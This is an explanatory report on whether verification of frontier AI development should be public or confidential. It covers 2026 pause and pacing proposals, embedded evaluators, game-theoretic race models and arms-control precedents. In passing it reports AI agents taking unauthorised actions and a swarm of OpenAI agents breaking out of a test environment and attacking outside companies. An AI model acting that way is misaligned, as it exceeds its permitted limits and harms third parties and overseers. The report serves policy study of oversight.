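# Public or confidential verification of AI development under competitive pressure

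## What does it mean to verify AI development in public or in confidence?

Verifying AI development means checking whether companies and governments that build advanced AI systems keep their agreements with others or the promises they have published. Some proposals would let anyone examine the evidence, while others would let only a few inspectors examine it and would tell everyone else only the result. The difference matters because developers compete, and the evidence that a company is keeping its commitments often overlaps with the information its rivals most want.

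Two pauses in the summer of 2026 are a small example. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, paused some of its training for two weeks. Its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Each company had seen its AI agents take unauthorised actions. The public learned of both pauses because the companies announced them.

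Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI would each have kept its pause going for a year if it could be sure the other had stopped too. Neither would want to stop alone because, as Anthropic's June 2026 post *When AI builds itself* puts it, "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". An announcement would hardly be enough. To be sure that OpenAI had stopped, Anthropic would have to know what the chips in OpenAI's data centres were running, which could mean reading OpenAI's training code, and OpenAI would need the same from Anthropic. OpenAI's side of this bargain is hypothetical, but Anthropic said in the same post that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if the other developers at or near the frontier (those with the most capable models of the day) did so in a way it could verify.

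Harack (2026) observes in *AI Verification* that most of those involved in making AI have reasons to restrict what others learn about their work. Companies fear that competitors will learn the insights their position depends on, and states fear that other states will find weaknesses in their industrial or military systems.

### The terms

Verification here means checking that a claim is true or that someone keeps a rule, using evidence that the checked party could not easily fake. A blog post about a pause is only a disclosure, because a developer could write it just as easily without pausing. Anthropic also distinguishes verification from detection, which is a lower standard. For example, satellite pictures of a new data centre might let a rival detect that somebody is building a large computing site without showing what the site is for.

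The prover is the party whose conduct is in question, and the verifier checks it. In an agreement between the United States and China, each government would be both. Harack points out that verifiers, like provers, have secrets. A test of whether a model can help with biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and a prover who has read the test in advance can train a system to pass it while defeating its purpose.

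An audit is a structured examination of a developer's models, practices or claims by someone outside the team responsible for them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a stricter definition for leading developers, under which third parties with deep and secure access to non-public information rigorously verify safety and security claims and judge the company against relevant standards. Auditors need this access because publishing more information is not enough on its own, as many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. The paper describes four levels of assurance, from examining a system within a fixed period to continuous verification meant to withstand deception. The weakest audits may verify little, because a company could make up most of what an auditor sees if the auditor reads only what the company has prepared.

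Two kinds of secret come up repeatedly. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and whoever copies them has the model. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods, such as architectures and training recipes, that let a developer get more from the same computing power. The two call for different precautions. Weights are enormous files, which a company can keep on guarded machines. A training recipe may be short enough for a visitor to remember, and Harack lists inspectors' ability to remember what they happen to see among the drawbacks of human inspection.

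These matter more than ordinary trade secrets because they could give their holder a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to dominate its rivals. Harack raises the case of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, which might give the state controlling it a permanent military advantage, though nobody knows how likely that is. If such a lead is possible, both shallow and deep inspections are dangerous. A shallow one could let a rival cheat on a pause and end up permanently ahead, while a deep one could reveal a method that gives somebody else the lead.

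### What is shown, and to whom

Verification of AI development is public if anyone can examine both the evidence and the verdict, and confidential if only named parties or machines see the evidence, whether or not the verdict is published. But a developer and its verifiers have to settle several questions separately, and vague wording tends to hide them. For instance, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks that outside evaluators get "appropriate" access, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) complain that it does not specify what this means in practice. They note that evaluators often work with limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

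Verification schemes can differ in what they disclose and who receives it. The least revealing disclosure is the verdict alone, that a company kept the rule or broke it. More revealing disclosures are, in order, the reasons for the verdict, the evidence behind it, the method of checking, and the model weights and algorithmic secrets. The recipient may be an auditor, the governments that are party to a deal, rival developers, a panel of chosen experts, or the public.

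Three proposals from 2026 show how widely the combinations can differ. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that outside evaluators work inside each leading company with access like an employee's. An August 2026 report from the American think tank IFP describes an "AI inspector", an AI system trusted by both sides that would examine sensitive material, report only what is necessary, such as that no breach occurred, and then have its memory wiped. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes Whole-Lab Inspection, which would go much further by putting American and Chinese inspectors inside the companies, with read-only access to code, work logs and internal communications.

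| What someone discloses | To an auditor | To governments party to a deal | To rivals or chosen experts | To the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict | | An AI inspector reports only that no breach occurred (IFP) | | |
| The reasons | | | | |
| The evidence | Evaluators inside the company follow its training and safety work (Amodei) | | | |
| The checking method | | | | |
| The secrets themselves | | American and Chinese inspectors can read the companies' code (AI Frontiers) | | |

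The empty cells are also possible arrangements, and one scheme can occupy several cells at once. If an auditor publishes a finding but withholds the documents, the verification is confidential and the verdict is public, so readers have to trust the auditor for the rest. Redaction, the removal of information from a report before publication, allows intermediate cases in which a reader might get most of the reasons but little of the evidence. Companies also redact their own reports. When Amodei cites Anthropic's efforts to inform the public about risk, he includes a link to a redacted risk report from August 2026.

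The checking method can also be more open than the evidence. Harack describes a procedure in which both sides inspect every byte of the checking software, which then runs on the prover's private data and gives the verifier only the result. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy tools, has demonstrated a similar procedure with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. More than one organisation had data to protect in that demonstration. Harack thinks the approach is ready for commercial models but would not rely on today's hardware to keep a great power's most sensitive secrets from another great power.

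The distinction between evidence and secrets is the one most likely to blur. A meter that records a data centre's electricity use can give some indication of the kind of work going on there without revealing sensitive information. The training code would be much better evidence, but it is also what a competitor wants. Much of the disagreement about verification is over whether evidence like the meter reading can ever be strong enough. Whole-Lab Inspection argues that states need not wait to find out, since human inspectors could monitor a slowdown now if politicians wanted one. IFP regards large-scale inspections as intrusive and would rather develop verification technology, though it admits that none of the tools is mature and that, even on optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world are working on them. Both could be right about the facts, since inspectors are available sooner but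 using them lets a rival government read the code.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Until recently, few people running AI companies had much use for a way to prove that they had slowed down. That changed between early June and mid-September 2026, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, the prospect of AI systems that design and build their own successors. Anthropic said it had not reached that point, but reported that by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase. If AI does the research, progress could become too fast for the people who are supposed to check it.

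In *When AI builds itself*, written for Anthropic and released on 4 June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued that the world should be able to slow or temporarily halt frontier AI development if it needed to, but they did not call for a pause. Verification is central to their proposal, since several well-resourced developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They acknowledged that this would be difficult because a training run is far easier to conceal than a missile silo and uses general-purpose inputs. They took some encouragement from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the 1987 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles, but conceded that such regimes took decades to build. They also left open what would trigger a pause, what would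 end it and who would adjudicate.

The reception was mixed. Internet Governance Project (2026) saw it as an old demand for a pause, now made with apparently more rational arguments. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think it was a genuine call to slow down.

Employees across the industry took up the theme on 28 July in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support international work on technical and institutional means of "deliberately" setting the pace of automated AI research. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 of them a few days later. The letter does not use the word "verification", but the need for it is easy to infer because the signatories say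 that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. IFP, which is sympathetic, found the request general enough to cover many different policies. It also spelled out the step missing from the letter, which is that when parties can gain by cheating, each needs a strong reason to trust that the others are keeping the agreement.

Amodei's own call followed on 12 September, after OpenAI had disclosed that a swarm of its agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei wrote that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, and proposed three steps. First, companies would let in the embedded evaluators, which he called the key step for making any commitment to pacing verifiable. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards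 and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

Anthropic committed to the first step at once. The Associated Press story *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that the evaluators would get desks in its offices, access badges and company laptops. *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (The Business Times) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly promised to do the same. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the direction and said the details needed work.

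The June and September calls differ on who would do the checking. Favaro and Clark wrote of developers verifying one another, so a company's rivals would need to receive at least a verdict they could believe. In Amodei's first step, the checking is done by outsiders with no model of their own to sell, which is easier for a company to accept. But this does less to reassure the Chinese government, which would have to trust evaluators invited in by American companies.

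Two months later, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and noted that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had advocated similar steps for the whole industry. He also called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, which is slightly at odds with the conditional offer Anthropic had made in June. This position makes the verifier's task harder. A full stop is comparatively simple to check because idle chips use little power, but checking a limit on the pace of development requires knowing what busy chips are doing.

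*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, challenged Amodei's use of the SALT agreements, the Soviet-American limits on strategic weapons, as a model. Satellites could count the missiles that SALT capped, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. IFP concluded from the same difficulty that without better tools for checking targeted limits, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

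## Does knowing a rival's progress make a race safer or more dangerous?

A company that learns its competitor is only weeks behind might agree to slow down, or it might drop a round of safety testing to stay in front. Proposals for pacing AI development rest on the idea that rivals behave better when they can see more of each other's progress. Researchers have studied the problem with small mathematical models of technology races, and a well-known one from 2013 suggests that this knowledge can make a race more dangerous.

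### A race in which the best score always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner builds an AI, so the other teams' precautions make no difference to the danger.

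A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a working AI, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Safety can set a team back by at most 1 point, so when µ is large, differences in capability outweigh almost anything a team could gain by reducing safety.

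Suppose two teams are at full enmity, meaning each considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster, and everyone knows both teams' capabilities. The trailing team has no reason to keep any precaution that might make it lose, so it cuts its safety to zero, which makes its score equal to its capability. The leader can then stay ahead only if its own safety is no greater than its lead. If it leads by 0.9, it can keep its safety at 0.9, which leaves a 10% chance of disaster. If it leads by 0.1, the chance of disaster is 90%.

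These figures fit the paper's general rule that the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Lower enmity helps because the laggard then has something to lose from a disaster. With a lead of 0.1, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety from 0.1 to 0.2.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, then at full enmity a team with capability c that picks safety s wins more often the larger c − s is, and it gains s on average when it wins. If its rival reasons the same way, the team does best by maximizing s × (c − s), which means setting s to half its own capability. A team with a capability of 1 therefore runs a 50% risk whatever its rival's capability. Publishing the capabilities would cut that risk to 10% if the rival's was 0.1 and raise it to 90% if the rival's was 0.9.

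So disclosure can help or harm in a particular race, depending on the gap. Averaging over all the capabilities that chance could hand out, the formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster for two teams at full enmity:

| Highest possible capability (µ) | Teams know no capabilities, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
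| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

A race is safest in every case when teams cannot tell whether they are strong or weak, because they all settle on the same fairly high level of safety, while a team that knows it is weak takes more risks. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to this state of ignorance, since people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

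Public knowledge is worse than private knowledge in the lower rows because it leads even two very strong teams to cut corners if their capabilities are close. When capabilities are private, only weak teams cut corners heavily, and since the stronger team wins, the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. As µ grows, close races become rarer, but races between two weak teams become rare much faster.

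The paper's abstract says that danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities, but the paper's formulas don't support so broad a claim. At full enmity, the private and public cases are equally risky whenever µ is 1 or less. At lower enmity, public knowledge can be safer. When µ and enmity are both 0.5, for example, the risk is 67% if everyone knows both teams' capabilities and 78% if each team knows only its own. The body of the paper acknowledges this and recommends encouraging teams to share information when enmity and µ are low and keeping it secret when they are higher. A footnote adds that secrecy can interfere with the trust that agreements between teams need.

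Disclosure in this model also shows a laggard how far behind it is, but gives it nothing that would help it catch up. Bostrom addressed the separate question of publishing methods in a later paper on openness.

### Races in which luck plays a part

Armstrong's rule for choosing the winner is severe, because a team that is ahead by a hair wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace it with a contest success function, a formula that turns a lead into a probability of winning. They write about two states rather than several teams, and call capability minus safety a state's performance, k. State A's probability of winning is

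exp(m·k_A) / (exp(m·k_A) + exp(m·k_B)).

The number m is the decisiveness of the race, or how strongly performance determines the winner. At m = 0, each state wins half the time whatever it does. A state whose performance is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 62% of the time when m is 5 and about 99% when m is 50. In the limit as m grows, the better performer always wins, as in Armstrong's model, and the equations reproduce Armstrong's results, including that the laggard abandons all safety at full enmity.

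*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft of the paper, explains more clearly what decisiveness would mean for AI. If the way to transformative AI is to run known algorithms on more computing power, whoever has the most chips will probably get there first, and the race is decisive. If it depends on finding a new algorithm, a weaker group might get there first by luck.

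The published paper compares the same three cases as Armstrong's, in which capabilities are unknown, privately known or publicly known. In the unknown case, no state knows even its own capability, which the paper treats as a lower bound on what real states know. Its example of private knowledge is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which operated in closed cities left off most maps. Its examples of public knowledge are the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953, though espionage could have the same result without anyone choosing to disclose their capability.

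Telling rivals about each other's capabilities has two opposing effects. If they learn that they are far apart, the laggard has little to gain from recklessness and the leader has room to be careful. If they learn that they are nearly level, both cut safety to get ahead. Which effect dominates on average depends on decisiveness (m). In Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulation, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, private knowledge is more dangerous than public knowledge when m is below about 6, and less dangerous above that. When m is close to zero, nobody takes risks, whether capabilities are unknown, private or public. The unknown case is always at least as safe as the private one.

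The switch happens because cutting safety slightly barely improves a state's odds of winning when luck matters a lot, so rivals who know they are evenly matched stop doing it. Rivals who cannot see each other's progress adjust more slowly. A state that knows it is weak suspects that it is behind and keeps taking risks, and the more luck matters, the more likely that state is to win with its dangerous project.

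The figure of 6 has no meaning outside that simulation, because m has no natural unit. The harm from publicity also depends on the other settings. With the same values of µ and enmity, Armstrong's formulas, which describe perfect decisiveness, give about 49.5% for both the private and public cases. The extra danger in this example therefore arises in races that are highly but not completely decisive.

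The paper also gives a historical example for each combination of knowledge and gap. The missile race is its example of private knowledge with a wide gap. In October 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build intercontinental missiles and discovered in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The space race is the example of public knowledge with a narrow gap, because everybody saw Sputnik in 1957 and the Americans launched a satellite four months later. The example of private knowledge with a narrow gap is South Africa, which built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race with its rivals. The example of public knowledge with a wide gap is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most of its members can see how far behind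 the nuclear powers they are and do not try to catch up.

With only one example for each combination, the history illustrates the reasoning but cannot test it. The missile case also fits imperfectly, because the Americans were reacting to a false claim rather than to a lack of information. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the race might not have happened if the Soviet Union had credibly shared its capabilities, but a government with four missiles has strong reasons not to prove how few it has. The case does show that disclosures of capability need checking too, because governments can easily exaggerate.

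Decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments could forecast the remaining work fairly well, and the project became secret and hurried. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge of capabilities is beneficial early in a technology's development or in a new field, and that private knowledge is safer near the end.

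This advice is hard to apply to AI because nobody has measured how decisive the race is. If AI systems do more and more of the research on their successors, a small lead could compound, which would presumably make the race more decisive and publishing each developer's position more dangerous. Developers would also most want to know where their rivals stand in that situation.

### How far to trust the models

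Both models describe a race that happens once. Each side chooses its level of safety, someone wins, and nobody can see what a rival did and respond. Real developers release several AI systems a year and revise their plans each time. Emery-Xu's model also allows only two teams, unlike Armstrong's, which allows any number. The AI race includes half a dozen serious companies and at least two governments.

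The other large simplification is that each unit of safety reduces performance by exactly one unit. A pause does slow development, but some safety work, such as training a model to follow instructions reliably, also makes it more useful to customers. In the basic versions, only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count too, the overall risk rose in all three states of knowledge, because each side gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. This version is probably closer to AI, where companies in second and third place also release powerful systems.

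In a plain-language summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own. They also point out that the top AI companies were publishing results about their capabilities while investing significantly in safety, which Armstrong's model would not predict. They attribute this to uncertainty about how the technology will develop, though companies might also invest in safety because of customers, regulators or their own staff.

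A little evidence comes from an experiment in which people played a race for money. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up participants who chose each round between a safe move, which took them forward 1 step, and an unsafe move, which took them forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Every unsafe move raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers predicted that people facing a higher maximum would play more safely, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups.

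The 338 participants were more likely to play unsafe if their opponent had done so on the previous move. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks and those ahead fewer, though this result was weaker and reached statistical significance only when the analysis included each player's first move. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses in advance, so the results are only suggestive. The experiment also had no version with hidden progress, which a test of Armstrong's claim would need. Still, players seemed to respond to a rival's conduct at least as much as to its position, and in Armstrong's and Emery-Xu's models, rivals cannot see each other's conduct.

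### News of a capability and proof of compliance

In both models, "public information" means that rivals know each other's capabilities, not that they can see each other's safety precautions or hold each other to a promise. A finding that it is dangerous for rivals to know about capabilities, for example that OpenAI has a model as good as Anthropic's, therefore does not apply to information about compliance, such as proof that OpenAI ran the safety tests it agreed to run.

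Adding a safety agreement to Armstrong's model can make both teams better off. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 0.5, and everyone knows that one leads by 0.1. Without an agreement, the leader sets its safety at 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. The leader's expected payoff is 0.2 and the laggard's is 0.1. If both teams instead promise full safety, the leader still wins, because the same amount comes off both scores, and the payoffs rise to 1 and 0.5.

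Both teams are far better off, but the laggard has a reason to cheat. If it secretly cut its safety to just under 0.9, it would overtake the leader and get almost 0.9 instead of 0.5. The leader needs proof that the laggard is keeping its promise, which more information about the laggard's capability would not provide. At full enmity, even proof would not be enough, because the laggard gets nothing whether it signs or not and would want something in return for signing.

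Katzke and Futerman write in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that verification, unlike commitment, does not change the payoffs, and each player would still defect if the other did. Verification can only help parties that prefer to comply as long as their rivals do.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) examine whether the great powers are in that position, using a model published by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risks. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most or all of the thinking that economic and military work requires. The country that reaches AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk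 of catastrophe. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a probability x of winning, where x is less than one half.

The outcome then depends on whether the expected gain from accelerating against a cautious rival, (0.5 − x)(A − B), is larger than the shared cost c. Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a cautious country has a one in four chance of beating an accelerating one. The expected gain from accelerating is then 2. If the shared cost is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. If the cost is 3, they are in a coordination game, in which each prefers to do what the other does.

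Verification would not help the two countries in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because each would accelerate even if it were certain that the other was holding back. In the coordination game, each would hold back if it had that certainty, so verification could help. A government's interest in verification ought therefore to depend on how dangerous it thinks the technology is. One that thinks talk of catastrophe is exaggerated will see inspections as a limit on its own freedom to accelerate.

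Cooperation can be sustained even in a prisoner's dilemma if the game is repeated. Abraham and colleagues analyse a version in which countries invest in each round until one of them reaches AGI, and each threatens to accelerate permanently if the other does. The threat can deter acceleration if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any particular round and if steady development brings greater benefits along the way than mutual racing. It weakens as AGI gets closer because less time remains to punish cheating. It also works only if countries can detect cheating, which is why the RAND researchers say cooperation needs robust ways to verify commitments.

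Their model assumes that both countries have the same information and the same view of the risks. A government that secretly believed c was small could sign an agreement intending to break it, and nothing in the model would reveal that intention. The researchers list this assumption as a limitation, along with the restriction to two players and the assumption that the full cost is incurred even if only one country accelerates.

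### Watching a rival over time

Two papers from 2026 model rivals who watch each other and react, which the one-shot models leave out. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms advance at full speed until each decides to stop for good, and the risk of disaster lasts until both have stopped. A firm that stops first is exposed until its rival notices, because the rival keeps gaining ground and adding to the danger. If firms take long enough to notice that a rival has stopped, neither may ever stop, and disaster is then certain. If they notice immediately, both stop by a definite point.

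Learning sooner that a rival has stopped does not always make a race safer. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that are unsure whether a rival is the type that would never stop. When detection is quick, a firm loses little by waiting for the other to stop first, and when trust is moderate, both may wait. Somewhat faster detection can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop early, while even faster detection can restore it.

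Their September paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), is about pacing rather than stopping. Two firms choose their speeds while safety research advances at a fixed rate below their maximum. Danger arises only when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. Each firm can hide a new model until it is deployed after a fixed delay, so a firm that has promised to keep pace with safety research can race undetected during that delay. If safety research advances at half the firms' maximum speed and the delay is six months, the cheating firm gains a lead equal to three months of progress at maximum speed before its rival can respond.

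A delay in seeing a rival's progress affects whether firms can keep to a safe pace only when the risk is intermediate. Pacing can then last only if the delay is shorter than some limit. When the risk is low, firms will not keep to a safe pace however well they can see each other, and when it is high, they can do so however long the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR, an independent group that tests AI models, could in effect shorten the delay by tracking models inside the companies before release.

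This result and Armstrong's seem opposed because the two papers allow different responses to information about a rival's capability. In Armstrong's race, the teams learn each other's capabilities once and can respond only by adjusting their own precautions. Here, a firm that sees its rival pull ahead can start racing too, and that prospect keeps both firms slow. The rule here also limits capability itself, so a report on how capable a rival's models are is also evidence of whether the rival is complying. Under this kind of agreement, which Amodei has in mind when he writes of limiting the rate of progress, information about capability is nearly the same as information about compliance.

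An evaluator might keep some of the benefit of transparency by reporting only that a company was under the limit, without saying by how much. Rivals would then know that nobody had exceeded the limit, but not how close they were to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms see each other's capabilities, so the model doesn't show whether reporting only compliance would work as well.

All of these models also omit the harm an inspection might do to the party being inspected. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a deal between two countries, counts the resources they use for monitoring, but notes that its game leaves out the damage transparency could do to a country's security.

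## Why do rivals refuse inspections, and how has arms control dealt with that?

Inspectors who visit a military base to look for forbidden weapons also see its defences, its other equipment and the condition of its troops. A government with no forbidden weapons may still want to hide these from an enemy. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their arms.

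### A deal that both sides want can still fail

Coe and Vaynman model two states. State B could build a new weapon in secret, and state A could respond by attacking or by arming itself. Both responses are expensive, so the two would do better with a deal in which B doesn't arm and A gives it better terms in their disputes. Any such deal has to meet two conditions:

- **Transparency:** the probability that A detects cheating must be high enough to deter B. The required probability rises if B could finish the weapon quickly or if the weapon would greatly change the balance of power.
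- **Security:** the monitoring must not teach A so much about B's weaknesses that A would rather attack or rearm than keep the deal.

The first condition sets a minimum level of monitoring and the second sets a maximum. If spies and satellites already provide the minimum, B need not admit inspectors. Otherwise B has to allow more monitoring, and a deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

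Inspections can make a deal impossible, as an invented example shows. Suppose states A and B have 100 to divide, and that without a deal they spend 10 on arming, leaving A with 50 and B with 40. A deal would save that 10 for them to share. But suppose any inspections thorough enough to deter B from arming would also show A how to win a war with small losses, so that A could get 65 by attacking. A would then keep the deal only if it got at least 65, and B would want at least 40, because it could always expel the inspectors and arm. Those shares add up to 105, so no division satisfies both. B therefore refuses inspections, A cannot tell whether B is arming, and they end up in the arms race that both wanted to avoid.

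In the model, distrust alone would not prevent a deal. If inspections revealed only whether B was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because B could let in enough inspectors to make detection likely. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that the main results also hold when both sides can arm.

The conflict between the two conditions is worse for some weapons than for others. Inspectors would check a ban on producing plutonium and enriched uranium by visiting a few large plants. To check a ban on turning those materials into bombs, they might have to visit many military bases, because the work is small in scale, quick and easy to pass off as testing ordinary explosives.

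### Evidence from Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive UN inspections. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear of a coup. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites like these. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters, and Saddam and his officials discuss the danger in captured recordings. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

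Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off the 2003 war would have been avoided. This is hard to establish, because the United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam and might not have stopped after a clean inspection. The recordings are better evidence for the narrower claim that an innocent government can have good reasons to keep inspectors out.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could check compliance. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so a limit on them would have needed inspectors. Britain refused inspections, partly because it did not want anyone to see what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers worried about France as well as enemies, because inspections might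 show the French that Britain's promise to defend them against Germany was worth little.

Cold War negotiators overcame this problem in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Satellites could not keep track of the mobile missiles it covered, so the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. American officials then realised they could not accept their own proposal, because it would expose stealth technology and radar to Soviet inspectors. The two sides settled on much narrower access, including a sensor at one missile factory that could identify banned missiles as they left without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Everyone understood that some cheating might go undetected. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals were using secrecy mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

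Governments make a political choice about how much undetected cheating to tolerate, as *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) shows with the 1963 test-ban talks. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, but neither number came from a technical expert. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

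Sceptics of arms control have a simpler explanation for its failures. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, contends that hostile governments will not limit the weapons their plans depend on, and that the United States is reluctant to act when it catches them cheating. In Coe and Vaynman's model, hostile aims do not matter if cheating is quickly detected and punished. The second objection is harder to answer because the model assumes that punishment follows detection. If governments overlook violations to keep a treaty alive, better inspections will not deter cheating.

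### Would the trade-off be milder for superintelligence?

Katzke and Futerman take up this argument in *The Manhattan Trap*. They expect the trade-off to defeat a treaty covering AI in general, but think states could manage it if they limited only the development of superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman rely on a distinction from Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), which compares technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and by how deeply each technology is integrated into armies and economies. Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, and what they see reveals more when the technology is deeply integrated. Ordinary AI has both problems. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would stand out because it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see under construction, and that nothing else in the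 economy would depend on it until it was finished. States could also protect their military secrets by keeping training clusters separate from the computers that run military AI.

They add that verification could be far from perfect and still suffice, because racing is so dangerous that a state would do it only if it expected its rival to race. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks its rival has at least a one in nine chance of doing the same. This threshold depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, the state would need to be at least 50% confident that its rival would hold back, and if it were above 10, the state would race even if it were certain of its rival's restraint.

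The claim that a superintelligence project would stand out has become harder to defend since Katzke and Futerman's paper appeared in December 2024. The companies closest to superintelligence also sell AI to the public, and the models they sell help develop the next ones. Satellite images cannot distinguish work on commercial products from work on superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge in a footnote that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or use much less computing power.

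Moving military computers elsewhere would not protect a company's training methods either, because those methods are part of the workload that an inspector would need to understand.

Katzke and Futerman also expect states to tolerate some leaks because a treaty would be so valuable. But if superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, a single missed violation or a leaked method that helped a rival get there would be very damaging. The high stakes therefore give states more reason to want a deal, but also raise the minimum monitoring they need and lower the maximum they will accept.

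Their case is strongest for an agreement not to build or run the largest clusters, because outsiders could check compliance largely from satellite pictures and power use. It is weaker for the pacing Amodei proposes, under which the clusters would keep running.

### Letting a third party see the evidence

Coe and Vaynman suggest one solution, a third party that sees whatever it needs to and reports only whether a state has complied. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them, comes fairly close to this.

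The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reproduces the agency's model agreements. The main one forbids inspectors to pass what they learn to any other state. The agency's staff and its Board of Governors, on which member governments sit, may receive only the specific information about a country that their work requires. A state can reject individual inspectors and require the agency to examine especially sensitive design documents on the state's own premises instead of receiving copies.

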